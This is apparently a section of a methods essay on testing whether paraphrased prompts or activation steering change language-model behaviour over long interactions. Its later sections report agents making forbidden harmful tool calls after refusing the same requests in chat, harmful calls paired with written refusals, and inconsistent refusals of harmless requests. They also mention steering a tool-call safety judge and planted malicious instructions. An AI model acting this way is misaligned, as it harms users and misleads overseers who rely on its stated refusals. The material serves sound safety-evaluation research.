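A one-step analysis works only if it examines the token that the software uses. If the model writes an explanation first, the distribution at the end of the prompt gives probabilities for the explanation's first word, not the verdict. *Agree to Disagree?* (2025), which examines tests of whether models use people's correct pronouns, shows mathematically how scoring a pronoun's probability at a fixed blank and letting the model write freely can give different results.

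### A rewording that leaves the reply unchanged

Suppose a bank's tester finds that "Please block my card" and "Can you block my card?" give nearly the same distribution for the first token of the reply. This shows that the replies start similarly. But if both usually start with "I", one reply could still be "I have blocked your card" and the other "I can't do that".

The tester has to sample complete replies after both messages, and score each reply under both, to show that the replies match. Comparing an outcome, such as whether the model blocks the card, is enough to show only that the difference doesn't matter. If customers can write back, the runs should include their follow-up messages. The tester can use a one-step ranking to choose which rewordings to test first, but should also test some that are ranked as harmless, because they may have a delayed effect.

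### An internal direction that seems not to matter

Researchers often associate a direction in a model's internal vectors with a concept, such as refusal. They can steer the model by adding a multiple of this direction, or remove the direction to see what changes. Even if removing it at one position leaves the next-token distribution unchanged, later tokens may still depend on it through the key-value cache.

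Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, gave models the first line of a rhyming couplet and replaced the internal vector at the line break with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. At the most effective layer of Gemma-3-27B, this changed the second line's rhyme, about eight tokens later, in 63 percent of samples. The experiment used only five pairs of prompts, so the true rate is uncertain.

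In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the same replacement had almost no effect, although the researchers could decode the coming rhyme from the vector at the line break. These models relied on the vector at the last word of the first line. A tester who tested only the line break could wrongly conclude that the models didn't use information about the rhyme.

A brief change can also have lasting effects. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) steered models only at the last token of the prompt. Across four models and five tasks, this often achieved much of the effect of steering at every token. It also influenced how models formatted their final answers after a stretch of reasoning. Zhu and Zhu prove that, under certain assumptions, changing one token's internal vector can have the same effect on an attention head's output as adding a word to the prompt. They state that this result doesn't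 make steering and prompting equivalent once the model generates freely.

Conversely, an intervention can strongly affect one token but have almost no effect on later actions. In *Says Block, Still Acts*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found a direction that controlled whether a model judged a tool call as "ALLOW" or "BLOCK". In Qwen3-32B, steering along this direction just before the verdict multiplied the odds of "BLOCK" by about 65. But it didn't change the model's later preference among tool calls any more clearly than steering along a random direction did.

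The text contained the verdict "BLOCK" in every condition of that test, so steering couldn't work by changing the written verdict. In a related test on a Mistral model, Chen and colleagues let the verdict vary. Swapping internal states then strongly affected the later preference, but only when the swap changed the verdict. An internal change can therefore affect an action by changing the text, and a test that holds the text fixed can't detect that effect.

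Some effects take several turns to appear. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) measured repetition in conversations with Llama-3.3-70B. With one steering method, the share of repeated four-token sequences within a reply rose from about 4 percent to 18 percent by the ninth turn, while it stayed stable with another. In *VERS* (2026), steering at paragraph breaks removed nearly all expressions of doubt, and the effect showed no sign of fading up to the 50th paragraph.

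Before calling a direction irrelevant, researchers need to remove it at several layers and positions, let the model write freely, and compare the results with those from removing a random direction of the same size. They also need to say which behaviours they measured. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) tracked 67 behaviours in three models and found that steering one often changed many others.

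### A safety property under paraphrase

*How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) provides about 10,000 prompts, grouped into close paraphrases, for finding harmless requests that a model accepts in one wording and refuses in another. Such a test examines only the response to one message, so even if a model's refusals seem consistent when testers reword a request in chat, the test doesn't show what an agent will do with its tools.

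In *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability*, Kim, Song and colleagues (2026) tested small models trained to do household chores in a text-based simulation, comparing their performance on a single question and on a whole task. They reworded one instruction, "put a book in sidetable", as "put a novel in the end table". When asked to match reworded names to a full list of objects, the trained seven-billion-parameter models were right nearly 80 percent of the time, but they typically completed fewer than 20 percent of the tasks that used such names.

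The agents often had the right object in front of them and didn't take it. During a task, objects appear gradually, so an agent that finds a book can't rule out that the next drawer holds something labelled "novel". The single question avoided this problem by listing every object. When Kim and colleagues added software that replaced the reworded name with the label of a likely match, success on these tasks rose by between 17.5 and 49.1 percentage points, with no further training.

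These failures concerned competence, but safety behaviour can also change when a model has tools. Gupta and colleagues gave five models similar harmful requests in chat and with tools. Qwen3-14B refused 75 percent of the requests in chat. With tools, it made a forbidden call for 52 percent of the requests it had refused in chat. Command R 7B had the lowest rate, 10 percent, but it rarely called any tool. The prompts with tools also named specific tools, so the wording may explain part of the gap.

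They also measured the signal along a refusal direction just before each model responded. A weaker signal predicted unsafe calls fairly well in all five models. But restoring the signal to its level in chat stopped only 13 to 34 percent of unsafe calls in four of the models. In the fifth, Gemma-3-27B, it stopped 90 percent, almost always because the model no longer called any tool. The signal could help a monitor, but a normal reading doesn't show that an agent is safe.

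A tester also has to record actions separately from text. In *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), 33.6 percent of the models' harmful tool calls came with a written refusal in the same turn. A behaviour map based only on written refusals would count these calls as safe.

Gupta and colleagues scored single tool calls without executing them. To support a claim about an agent, testers would have to run the original and reworded requests through complete tasks and check every call. Some runs should include pressure that arises later in the task, such as a tool error or a malicious instruction in a document that the agent opens.

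### A protocol for the stronger claim

A study that wants to claim that two prompts lead to the same long-run behaviour could proceed as follows:

1. Before any runs, write down the prompts, the users and tools, the behaviour map and the tolerance. For example, the rate of forbidden tool calls might have to stay within two percentage points.
2. Run one of the prompts in two separate batches to see how much the results differ by chance.
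3. If there are many rewordings, rank them by their effect on the next token. Test those with the largest effects and a random sample of the rest.
4. Run both prompts in the same environments, including some with tool failures and unexpected user messages. Base the number of runs on the rarest event that matters.
5. Use teacher forcing to score the histories from both prompts under both prompts. Report the average difference and the largest one, with the text that came before it.
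6. Start more runs from the prefixes with the largest differences, and from dangerous situations that ordinary runs seldom reach. Report these results separately.
7. Claim equivalence only if the whole confidence interval for the difference in outcomes lies within the tolerance, and only for the environments tested. Finding no significant difference isn't enough, because a small study can easily miss a large one. With success rates near one half, it takes about 3,100 runs of each prompt to get a 95 percent interval of plus or minus 2.5 percentage points.
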